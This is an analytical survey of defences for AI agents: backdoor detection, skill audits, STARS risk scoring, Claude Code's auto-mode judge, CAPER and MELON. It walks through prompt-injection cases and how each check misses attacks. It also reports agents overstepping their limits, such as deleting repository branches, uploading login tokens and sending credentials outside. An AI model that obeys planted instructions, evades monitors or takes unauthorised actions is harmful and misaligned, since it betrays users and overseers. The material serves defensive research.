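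An attacker can also edit a model's weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, did this to models used as agents, then had AI agents build a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the weights. The detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones, without a clean version of each model for comparison. Microsoft's scanner might work poorly on edited models, because they may have no poisoned training examples to reproduce.

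At least one detection method that worked on chat models has worked poorly on agents. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual probabilities in the tokens a model writes. In agents that worked over several steps, the difference in probability between the attacker's tokens and others was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled the agent. One likely reason is that planning, memory and tool results come between the trigger and the harm.

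### Runtime Skill Audit

Lan and Xiao's Runtime Skill Audit runs each skill in an isolated copy of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Unlike RouteGuard, it also covers scripts and other files.

A language model first profiles the skill by listing the tools it might use, the sensitive files or stored memory it might touch, and any known attack patterns that fit. The system then writes realistic user requests aimed at those risks and sets up conditions in which harm could appear. For the file organiser, it would put a fake auth.json in the folder and ask the agent to tidy up.

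The agent carries out each request with only that skill enabled, while the system records its tool calls, file access and network requests. If the run fails before reaching the suspicious part, another model tries to repair the setup. If the skill needs a service that the sandbox lacks, such as Gmail, the system supplies a fake version that records what the skill tries to do. A language model then labels the recorded behavior harmless, harmful, harmful but blocked, or uncertain.

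One skill in the tests was described as a tool for tidying up reports. Its script was written to search the text for words such as "archive", then assemble the path of the agent's login file from fragments and prepare to send the file away. The agent read the script and refused to run it. The audit still classed the skill as malicious, based on the code the agent had read during the run rather than on an observed theft.

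Lan and Xiao tested 50 malicious skills, built from earlier attack benchmarks, and 50 harmless ones from OpenClaw's public collection. They compared their system with six scanners that examine a skill without running it, including these three:

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime Skill Audit | 88% | 8% |
| SkillScanner | 70% | 12% |
| SkillScanner with a language model as judge | 98% | 90% |
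| Aguara | 64% | 14% |

The paper reports 90% accuracy for the audit and 77% for SkillScanner, but the rates in the table imply 79% for SkillScanner, which reduces the audit's lead from 13 points to 11.

The false-alarm rate may also be higher than the reported 8%. Lan and Xiao sorted the skills by use, and 31 of the malicious ones involved networks, payments or messages. None of the harmless skills fell into those categories, so the test doesn't show how often the audit would flag a harmless payment or email skill. Even at 8%, a marketplace with 100 malicious skills among 10,000 would get about 790 false alarms and 88 correct ones. Lan and Xiao also don't report a separate detection rate for skills with hidden triggers.

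In another test, Lan and Xiao rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds to make them look less suspicious. SkillScanner caught none after the first round and Aguara none after the second, while the audit still caught 19 or 20. But the scanners' scores determined which versions went on to the next round, so the attack was optimised against the scanners. The result doesn't show how well the audit would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

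Despite its name, Runtime Skill Audit checks a skill before it is used. It has to invent requests, prepare a sandbox and run the agent, and its verdict applies to the skill as a whole. It doesn't monitor later use, and Lan and Xiao acknowledge that a request the audit never tried could trigger behaviour that it missed.

Their results come from an agent that called tools, as do those in "SilentCall", "Lazare, veni foras" and "BackdoorAgent". The results for Anthropic's probe, Microsoft's scanner, the shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, and Haselhorst and colleagues' model comparison come from models that only wrote text.

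## Scoring each call against the user's request: STARS

STARS is a research system from 2026. Unlike Runtime Skill Audit, it scores each call to a skill or tool when the agent proposes it, using the user's actual request and the session so far. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the host uses it to decide whether to allow the call, block it, or escalate it by holding it for a person or a second model to review.

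### Capability risk and activation risk

STARS distinguishes capability risk from activation risk. Capability risk is the harm a skill could do with the access it has. A skill that can read files and send email has the same capability risk in every session. Activation risk is the danger of one call in its context. It is low if the user asked the agent to email a report to a colleague, and high if the instruction to email it came from a stranger's web page. A fixed permission system accounts only for capability risk.

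*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories, collects details of the computer it runs on and sends its report to an outside address. These actions are appropriate if the user asked for an analysis that includes those details and for the report to go to that address. But if the user only wanted a local summary of risky recent changes, the skill is reading secret keys and sending data out unnecessarily.

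Wu and colleagues call an action over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or the task does not need it. To find out whether the task needs it, they run the skill with and without the action and have a language model judge whether the user would still get what they asked for. They confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or about 10%. They also generated 16,743 user requests, each meant to lead a skill to a suspicious action, and confirmed a problem in 7,033 of them (42%). They did not confirm one in the rest, so knowing that a skill contained a suspicious action was usually not enough to tell whether the action was wrong for a given request. *SkillAudit* (2026) similarly distinguishes whether a risky pattern exists in a skill from whether the agent triggers it in use.

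An action suggested by outside text can be an attack or a necessary step in the user's task, so a simpler rule that blocked every such action would also stop legitimate tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a user asks for a summary of a Slack conversation, and a malicious message in it tells the agent to find a private document and send it to an outside address. The rule would correctly block this. In the second, a user asks the agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to fetch it and enter it on a confirmation page. The agent can't log in without following these instructions, but the rule would block it from doing so.

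### How STARS scores a call

STARS first computes a static score, which measures capability risk and doesn't depend on the request. Each permission has a weight: 1.00 for running code or using a database, 0.65 for reading or writing files, 0.63 for network access and 0.24 for email. The skill's origin also has a weight, which is 0.34 for an unverified source, 0.09 for an official one and 0.06 for a community one. STARS caps the static score at 0.40.

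Some of these weights are odd. A community skill counts as slightly safer than an official one, and email counts as a minor permission even though attackers can use it to send data out. The developers may have fitted the weights to their own benchmark, in which case other users would need to set their own.

STARS then computes a contextual score for the call, using fixed rules rather than a language model. It uses five kinds of evidence:

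- cues in the user's request that suggest a risky intent
- how sensitive the call's arguments are, such as the path of a key file
- how trustworthy the sources behind the call are
- what the agent has already done in the session
- whether untrusted data flows into a risky action, such as an outgoing message

The first two describe the request and the call, and the other three describe the context. In simplified form, the contextual score is:

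contextual score = request part + 0.25 × gate × context part

The gate scales the effect of the context and has a minimum of 0.08. STARS then puts the static and contextual scores on a common scale and takes their weighted average, called the blend. It compares the blend with one threshold for escalating and a higher one for blocking. The developers don't report how long this takes.

A host using STARS would have to collect the evidence itself. For example, it would need to record that an address in a tool call came from an email, not from the user.

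### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and send the summary to a colleague. In one version, an email contains a planted instruction to send the summary to an outside address, and the agent proposes a call that does so. In the other, no email contains such an instruction, and the proposed call sends the summary to the colleague. The weights below are the published ones, but the inputs are invented. A higher number always means more risk.

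| Evidence | Published weight | Planted instruction | No planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the request | 0.1046 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sensitivity of the arguments | 0.0493 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Distrust of the sources | 0.2990 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Session history | 0.3944 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Untrusted data in a risky action | 0.1526 | 1.0 | 0 |

This example rescales the weights to add up to 1 within each part. In the request part, intent has 68% of the weight and the arguments have 32%. In the context part, the weights are 35%, 47% and 18%.

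The request part is the same in both versions: 0.68 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.196. The context part is 0.73 with the planted instruction and 0.05 without it. With the gate set to 1, the contextual scores are:

planted instruction: 0.196 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.38

no planted instruction: 0.196 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.21

To put the scores on a common scale, STARS uses the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. For the static score, that range is 0.1019 to 0.4019, so a static score of 0.25 becomes (0.25 − 0.1019) / 0.3 = 0.49. For the contextual score, the range is 0 to 0.3202. The call with the planted instruction is above the top of the range, so its score becomes 1. The other call's score becomes 0.21 / 0.3202 = 0.65. The default blend gives the static score a weight of 0.55 and the contextual score a weight of 0.45:

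planted instruction: 0.55 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.72

no planted instruction: 0.55 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.56

The decision depends on the thresholds. The developers list one pair as their default, but also tested others:

| Escalate at | Block at | Planted instruction (0.72) | No planted instruction (0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.70 | Block | Escalate |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | Escalate | Allow |

The default thresholds stop the attack but also interrupt the harmless call. They would interrupt every call to this skill, because its static score alone contributes 0.27 to the blend. The higher thresholds let the harmless call through but could never block a call to this skill, because the contextual score can add at most 0.45, which limits the blend to 0.72.

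The developers describe a similar case from their tests, in which text from an outside email influenced an outgoing message. The static methods allowed the call, as did the contextual score on its own, but the blend escalated it.

### SIA-Bench and its labels

The developers tested STARS on SIA-Bench, a benchmark they built for this purpose. Each of its 3,000 records has a user request, a proposed skill, the context at that moment and a label for the right decision (allow, escalate or block). For their main tests, they used one part of the benchmark with familiar kinds of risk and another with 450 records of indirect prompt injection, which they held out to see how STARS handled an unfamiliar type of attack.

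Each record also has a target risk between 0 and 1. The decision label supplies 65% of the target, and the other 35% comes from a heuristic that separates riskier calls from safer ones with the same label. On the validation data, which the developers used for tuning, the average target was 0.04 for calls to allow, 0.49 for calls to escalate and 0.94 for calls to block.

This heuristic draws partly on the same kinds of evidence as the STARS scorer, which can make the scorer look better than it is. When the developers compared the contextual score with a target that left out the heuristic, the rank correlation on the held-out attacks was 0.08 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). When the heuristic supplied a fifth of the target, the correlation rose to 0.19.

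The developers' main measure doesn't have this problem, because it is based only on whether a call belongs to the high-risk group. It stayed the same for every mixture of label and heuristic.

### How well the scores rank dangerous calls

That measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision that Wang and colleagues used for MindGuard. Its baseline is again the share of positive cases, about 36% for the held-out records and 17% for the familiar ones.

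| Method | Held-out injection attacks | Familiar risks |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every call | 0.364 | 0.169 |
| Static score | 0.339 | 0.188 |
| Agent-Audit, a static scanner | 0.380 | 0.169 |
| Contextual scorer, text only | 0.399 | 0.189 |
| Contextual scorer, all evidence | 0.405 | 0.195 |
| Blend | 0.439 | 0.204 |

The blend was the best method on both sets, but all the scores were close to the baseline. The static score was below the baseline on the held-out attacks, so permissions and provenance alone gave no useful ranking there.

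The blend improved on the baseline by about 20% on both sets. The absolute gain was about twice as large on the held-out attacks (0.075 against 0.035), where the baseline was also about twice as high.

If a reviewer had time for only a tenth of the calls in the held-out set, they would check the 45 with the highest scores. The published rates imply that 25 of the blend's top 45 were high-risk, compared with about 16 in a random selection. This would help the reviewer, but they would still miss 139 of the set's 164 high-risk calls. With the contextual score alone, 24 of the top 45 were high-risk, so adding the static score gained only one call.

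On familiar risks, the published rates are also consistent with a set of 450 records. The blend's top 45 calls included 9 high-risk ones, while a random 45 would include between 7 and 8 on average. A random selection would do as well about a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the ranking helped.

### Why better ranking came with worse calibration

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual risk. For instance, about 70% of the calls that score about 0.7 should be dangerous. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups calls by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual share of dangerous calls in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If half the calls score 0.7 but only 40% of them are dangerous, and the other half score 0.1 and 10% of them are dangerous, the error is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15.

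Calibration matters when an operator sets a threshold. The operator might block calls that score above 0.75, assuming that most of them are attacks, but this may not be true if the score is poorly calibrated.

On the held-out attacks, the calibration error was 0.289 for the contextual score and 0.298 for the blend. On familiar risks, it was 0.216 for the contextual score, 0.277 for the blend, and 0.149 for the static score. According to *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), an error above 0.10 is typically considered poor, so none of these scores should be read as a probability.

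Ranking and calibration can move in opposite directions because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. If a detector doubled every score, the order would stay the same, but a call with a 40% risk would score 0.8. STARS does something similar when it puts the scores on a common scale. In the worked example, this raised a contextual score from 0.21 to 0.65, although the call had not changed. On the validation data, giving the contextual score more weight in the blend improved the ranking of high-risk calls but tended to make calibration worse.

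The common scale also loses information about the highest scores. Every contextual score above 0.3202 becomes 1, so STARS can't use context to tell the most suspicious calls apart. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a content-moderation guard with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust its threshold. When the researchers limited false positives to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

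Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores an agent's planned tool calls. It converts the raw scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. This cut the calibration error on synthetic data by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged. It works only if the labelled examples resemble the calls in real use, and an unfamiliar type of attack may not resemble them.

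### Blocking more attacks also blocks more legitimate work

The developers searched 2,940 combinations of blend weights and thresholds on the validation data and compared two of them. They chose the "continuous-risk-first" policy mainly for its ranking, using calibration to break ties. It uses the default blend weights, escalates at 0.60 and blocks at 0.75. They chose the "threshold-first" policy for the quality of its final decisions. It gives the contextual score 65% of the weight, escalates at 0.30 and blocks at 0.35.

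| Test set | Result | Continuous-risk-first | Threshold-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | Malicious calls caught | 15.7% | 51.9% |
| Held-out attacks | Harmless calls blocked | 0.0% | 33.8% |
| Held-out attacks | Tasks completed | 88.9% | 51.3% |
| Familiar risks | Malicious calls caught | 2.5% | 23.8% |
| Familiar risks | Harmless calls blocked | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Familiar risks | Tasks completed | 91.9% | 72.6% |

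The held-out rates fit a set of 216 malicious and 234 harmless calls. On those numbers, the continuous-risk-first policy caught 34 of the 216 malicious calls. The threshold-first policy caught 112 but also blocked 79 of the 234 harmless calls. Some harmless tasks also failed without a block, probably because STARS had escalated them.

In the worked example, the blend under the threshold-first policy would be 0.82 with the planted instruction and 0.59 without it. Both are above 0.35, so STARS would block the harmless summary along with the attack.

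Neither policy would work well as an automatic block. Suppose again that an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates measured on held-out data, the threshold-first policy would catch about 5 of them and block about 3,400 harmless calls. The continuous-risk-first policy would catch 1 or 2. It blocked no harmless calls in the test, but the test included only 234 of them, so the true rate of false blocks could still be about 1%.

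Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The continuous-risk-first policy has the same blend weights as the default, and thresholds don't affect calibration error, so the two should have the same error. But the paper reports 0.098 for this policy on the held-out attacks and 0.298 for the blend in the main results. The two policies being compared also have identical ranking results to four decimal places, even though they weight the static and contextual scores differently. The policy comparison may therefore use a score that the developers processed differently. The trade-off between catching attacks and completing tasks is large enough that this probably doesn't change the overall picture, but the exact rates are less certain.

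Hossain and colleagues give their score a smaller role in NEXUS, which checks plans for violations using nine fixed rules and a scan of the arguments. NEXUS blocks any plan with two or more critical violations. If there is exactly one, the score determines whether NEXUS blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. NEXUS can also send a plan back for revision. On 128 synthetic plans, using the score raised the share that got the right response from 37% to 64%. It didn't help separate safe plans from unsafe ones, which the rules already handled.

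NEXUS also shows why a score needs to depend on the request. On AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with similar benign ones, NEXUS had an F1 of 0.591 with or without its score. The two requests in a pair often led to the same tools, and the score is based on features of the plan, such as its length and whether it deletes anything. STARS checks the request for signs of intent, but its developers did not test it on these pairs.

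### How many calls to escalate

Escalating a doubtful call seems safer than allowing it, but only if the reviewer examines the call carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but a user who approves nearly everything may also approve an attack.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this problem with 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen to be hard to judge. A guard scored each action and escalated those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

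The smallest share of dangerous actions, 42%, got past both the guard and the reviewer when the guard escalated 64% of all actions. When it escalated everything, 57% got through because the reviewer was too tired to catch them. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it. The figures are high because the guard was weak on these difficult cases.

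An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, this attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

These results are a reason for caution about STARS's default escalation threshold of 0.10. STARS has an optional later stage that suggests repairs for flagged calls. The blend triggered this stage 326 times on the 450 held-out records and 230 times on the familiar ones. A reviewer who had to examine that many calls would have little time for each.

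*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) offers a more systematic way to choose a threshold. The operator scores and labels a set of completed agent runs, decides how much risk is acceptable, and picks the largest threshold that keeps the estimated risk below that level. The paper notes that sending every case to a human may be safe but isn't useful. The people labeling the runs would also have to agree on the labels, which may be difficult. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from the point of view of three reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

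### What the context adds

The developers also tested how much each kind of context contributed. On the validation data, the contextual scorer's area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.216 with text alone to 0.231 when it also used source trust, session history and the flow of untrusted data. Its rank correlation with the target rose from 0.085 to 0.130.

Removing any one of these three signals made little difference. Without session history, which has the largest weight, the area under the curve rose slightly, to 0.234, while the rank correlation fell to 0.098. Removing source trust or data flow changed almost nothing. The signals may overlap, since an instruction from an untrusted email affects all three. The developers concluded that the context signals help when used together and that no single one is essential. There is therefore little evidence that tracking the flow of untrusted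 data is worth the effort on its own.

Static screening did better in at least one test, which used familiar records selected by the developers that resemble SkillJect, an attack that hides malicious instructions in skills. A static list of forbidden capabilities reached an area of 0.327, compared with 0.196 for the contextual scorer, which placed none of the high-risk calls in its top 10%.

The developers draw a narrow conclusion that fits these results. They recommend scoring calls against the request as triage, so that reviewers see the riskiest ones first, and keeping static screening as well. They treat setting the thresholds as a separate decision for each operator, who has to weigh missed attacks against interrupted work.

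## Judging each call with a second model run: Claude Code and MELON

STARS applies fixed rules to each call. A language model can judge calls more flexibly, because it can check whether the user's request justifies each one. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model, the judge, for this check. MELON instead runs the agent's own model a second time with the user's request hidden. If the second run produces the same call, MELON treats it as the result of planted instructions.

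### Which calls Claude Code checks

Claude Code originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox or use a flag that turned off all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the first version of auto mode, which was meant to replace that flag. Anthropic had logged incidents in which its own agents went too far. One misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

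Many calls never reach the judge. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them later through version control. The judge checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project.

Users can also write rules that always allow certain commands. Auto mode keeps the narrow ones but suspends any rule it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every Python command. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules with practically the same effect.

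In the SSH example, the file reader belongs to an MCP server, so the judge would check the call that reads the key. If the agent used Claude Code's built-in file reader instead, the first check would probably come later, when the agent tried to send the key out.

### What the judge receives and what auto mode withholds

Auto mode sends the judge the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's other text and all tool results.

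It removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the judge to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. It removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for validation. The judge doesn't see the file, but it can still detect that the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and that the user didn't ask for this.

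The disadvantage is that the judge can't trace where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list from one it made up. STARS relies on this kind of evidence to score the trustworthiness of sources and the flow of untrusted data. Anthropic leaves it out to keep hostile text away from the judge.

In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results to the judge's input made it worse at handling overeager actions. When shown only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the judge had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

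The judge follows a written policy with more than twenty rules that block actions such as mass deletion, turning off logs and sending internal data outside. A short list of exceptions allows routine actions, such as installing software packages that the project already lists. The judge then checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and the judge treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

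When an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent, the agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so any action they include looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the judge when the agent delegates the work, while the judge can still compare the instructions with the real user's request. It runs the judge again on the subagent's full record before the results go back to the agent.

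### A fast stage and a slow stage

The judge works in two stages. The first tells it to block when in doubt and to answer with a single token, yes to block or no to allow. If it answers yes, the second stage gives it the same input and asks it to reason step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage and skip the slower reasoning.

Anthropic measured the error rates on three datasets: real tool calls by its employees, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, and artificial attempts to send data out.

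| Test data | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the 17% and 0.4% figures and describes auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

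The 17% miss rate is nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the judge treated this as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's prompt but found no version that did more good than harm.

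A false-positive rate of 0.4% is low, but it applies to every harmless call. If the errors were independent, an agent making 50 harmless calls would have an 18% chance of at least one false block. If an organisation's agents made 10,000 calls a day, 10 of them dangerous, a guardrail with these error rates would catch about 8 dangerous calls and block about 40 harmless ones.

A false block does limited damage because the agent can continue. Auto mode returns the refusal to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

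### Overeager agents and planted instructions

An overeager agent does more than the user would approve while trying to help, with no attacker involved. For example, it might hit a login error and start searching configuration files for other people's credentials. Anthropic tuned the judge mainly for this behaviour and for honest mistakes, and the 17% miss rate applies only to overeager actions.

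Auto mode has a second defence against planted instructions. A separate detector scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. To succeed, a planted instruction therefore has to influence the agent despite any warning and lead to a call that the judge accepts.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this in July 2026. The test had 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But with all permission checks turned off, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is weak evidence of what the judge adds. The results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic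 reviewer.

Neither defence helps much if the malicious instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like a routine task but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. As Anthropic points out, a check based on the user's intent has nothing to flag when the user supplies the instruction. Only limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped the attack.

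### Changes since March 2026

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. The handbook also states that a repository's own settings files can't switch a user into auto mode, which closes one route for an attacker who controls the repository.

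Anthropic also gave the judge information about whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command might discard uncommitted work. This makes up for some of the information the judge lacks because it doesn't see tool results. A new category, "hard denies", covers actions the judge should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets outside. That rule might have stopped the credential theft in the February exercise, although Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

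The safety company Apollo Research tested the judge with artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened it, the judge missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Part of the test set stayed hidden from Anthropic, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks it had studied.

In another study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at one point a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on real projects.

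Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different kinds of work.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Another team found a much higher miss rate when it tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for managing software systems (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). In each request, the user's aim was clear, but the exact target, how much damage was possible or the level of risk was not. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

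Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) never reached the judge, because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same result. On clean-up tasks, where this was most common, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

The judge also did poorly on the 160 actions it did check, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that were hard to interpret. But their results fit Anthropic's finding that the judge too often accepts vague consent. They ran the test in or before April, so it doesn't cover the later changes.

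Another weakness is that a command's text may not show what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to remove old build files and recompile a program, and proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what this command deletes, so the same command can delete only the build files in one project and the source code as well in another.

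Auto mode's policy requires the judge to consider what a script does as well as the command that starts it. The judge can do this if the agent wrote the script, because the contents appear in an earlier tool call. If the script was already in the project, its contents would appear only in a tool result, which the judge doesn't receive.

Wu and colleagues built a competing system, CAPER, that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it tried to make. A judge model then compares this record with the user's request. If the judge blocks the command, CAPER restores the project to its earlier state.

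They compared the two systems on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They ran both systems inside Claude Code with the same agent and judge model, so the main difference was whether the judge saw the effects of the command:

| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
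|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The judge was an OpenAI model and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, so this tests auto mode's design, not Anthropic's own judge. Wu and colleagues also built this benchmark around the weakness that CAPER addresses. They then used 682 tasks from SABER, another team's benchmark, which covers planted instructions, mistakes by the agent and requests that are dangerous given the state of the project. The gap was smaller on SABER, where 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with CAPER.

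Making the judge stricter wouldn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave CAPER's judge the full dialogue but no record of effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and the judge blocked 61.8% of their harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With the observed effects, 7.8% ended in harm and CAPER blocked 1.0% of the twins.

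CAPER can undo changes only inside its isolated copy, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. A malicious script could detect the trial and do nothing harmful until later. Wu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### MELON: running the step again without the request

MELON protects against indirect prompt injection and doesn't need a judge to interpret the user's intent. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that an agent's next action normally depends on what the user asked for. When a planted instruction takes over, the action depends mainly on the text that contains it. In that case:

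P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

Suppose a user asks an agent to create a directory at the location given in a project's notes. The agent might create the directory 95% of the time when it sees both the request and the notes, but only 2% of the time when it sees the notes alone. If the notes also tell the agent to read an SSH key, and it obeys, it might read the key about 90% of the time in both cases. Removing the request barely changes how often the agent reads the key, which suggests that the notes caused that action.

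MELON runs the model twice at each step and compares the tool calls, rather than calculating these probabilities. The original run has the full context, while the masked run has the tool results but not the user's request or the agent's earlier actions.

Deleting the request sometimes led the model to treat the tool results as examples to imitate and make arbitrary calls. Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. They also combine all the tool results into one block of text and add two short examples of how to respond. If the tool results contain no instructions, the masked run should make no calls.

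MELON uses a text-embedding model to turn each call into a vector, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between calls from the two runs exceeds a threshold. It compares only the calls because the accompanying text can differ even when both runs follow the same planted instruction.

### A worked example

In the example with the poisoned notes, the agent may create the directory first and read the key afterwards. The masked run has no directory to create, so it goes straight to the key. MELON would miss the attack if it compared only calls made at the same step. It therefore keeps every call from the masked run in a cache:

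| Step | Original run | Masked run | Calls in the cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create the directory | Read the SSH key | Read the SSH key | No match, so the call runs |
| 2 | Read the SSH key | Read the SSH key | Read the SSH key | Match, so MELON raises an alarm |

If the agent ignored the planted instruction, the original run would never try to read the key and MELON would raise no alarm. Zhu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because raising an alarm whenever the masked run made any call would have stopped agents that were resisting the attack and doing their job.

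The same comparison can't detect overeager actions. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches and it deletes too many, the deletion depends on the request, so it wouldn't appear in the masked run. Auto mode's judge could catch this action because it checks whether the user authorised it.

MELON also doesn't identify which passage caused the call. To find it by the same method, a defender would have to remove one passage at a time and rerun the model. With 40 passages, that could take 40 extra runs per step, whereas MELON needs one. MindGuard avoids these runs by using attention to estimate each passage's contribution.

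### Results on AgentDojo and likely false alarms

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, which places malicious tasks at chosen points in the tool results an agent reads. The benchmark measures how often the attacker's task succeeds and how often the agent still completes the user's task. The tests covered three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B), four kinds of attack and five competing defences.

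The MELON paper reports that MELON had a lower average attack success rate than all five defenses it was compared with, and that agents still completed many of the users' tasks. A version called MELON-Aug, which also adds protective wording to the prompt, did best. On GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate to 0.32%, while the agent completed 68.72% of the users' tasks. The tested models are old by now, and newer ones may resist these attacks better on their own, which would leave fewer attacks for MELON to prevent.

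The task completion rate doesn't measure false alarms. An agent may fail because MELON stopped a legitimate call, but also because MELON stopped a real attack before the task was finished or because the model couldn't do the task anyway.

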